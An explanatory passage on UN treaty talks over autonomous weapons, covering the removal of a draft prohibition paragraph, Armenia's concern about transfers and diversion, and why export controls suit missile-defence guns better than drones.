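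The UN human rights office warned before the conference that weapons targeting people could become easier for armed groups and criminals to get unless states prohibit them. A treaty could make the weapons harder for criminals to buy, even though criminals wouldn't obey it. The December draft included a paragraph against making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully, with narrow exceptions for training and countermeasures. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair removed the paragraph on 3 September because some delegations rejected the word "shall" and he thought "should" might weaken existing duties. Armenia regretted that the draft did not address transfers or the risk of weapons being diverted to other users.

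Export rules would work better for missile-defence guns than for drones, because few companies make the guns and they are hard to hide. Someone with a commercial drone, a small explosive and image-recognition software may not need an arms dealer. States that accept strict limits on their own drones may therefore still need automatic defences against other people's.
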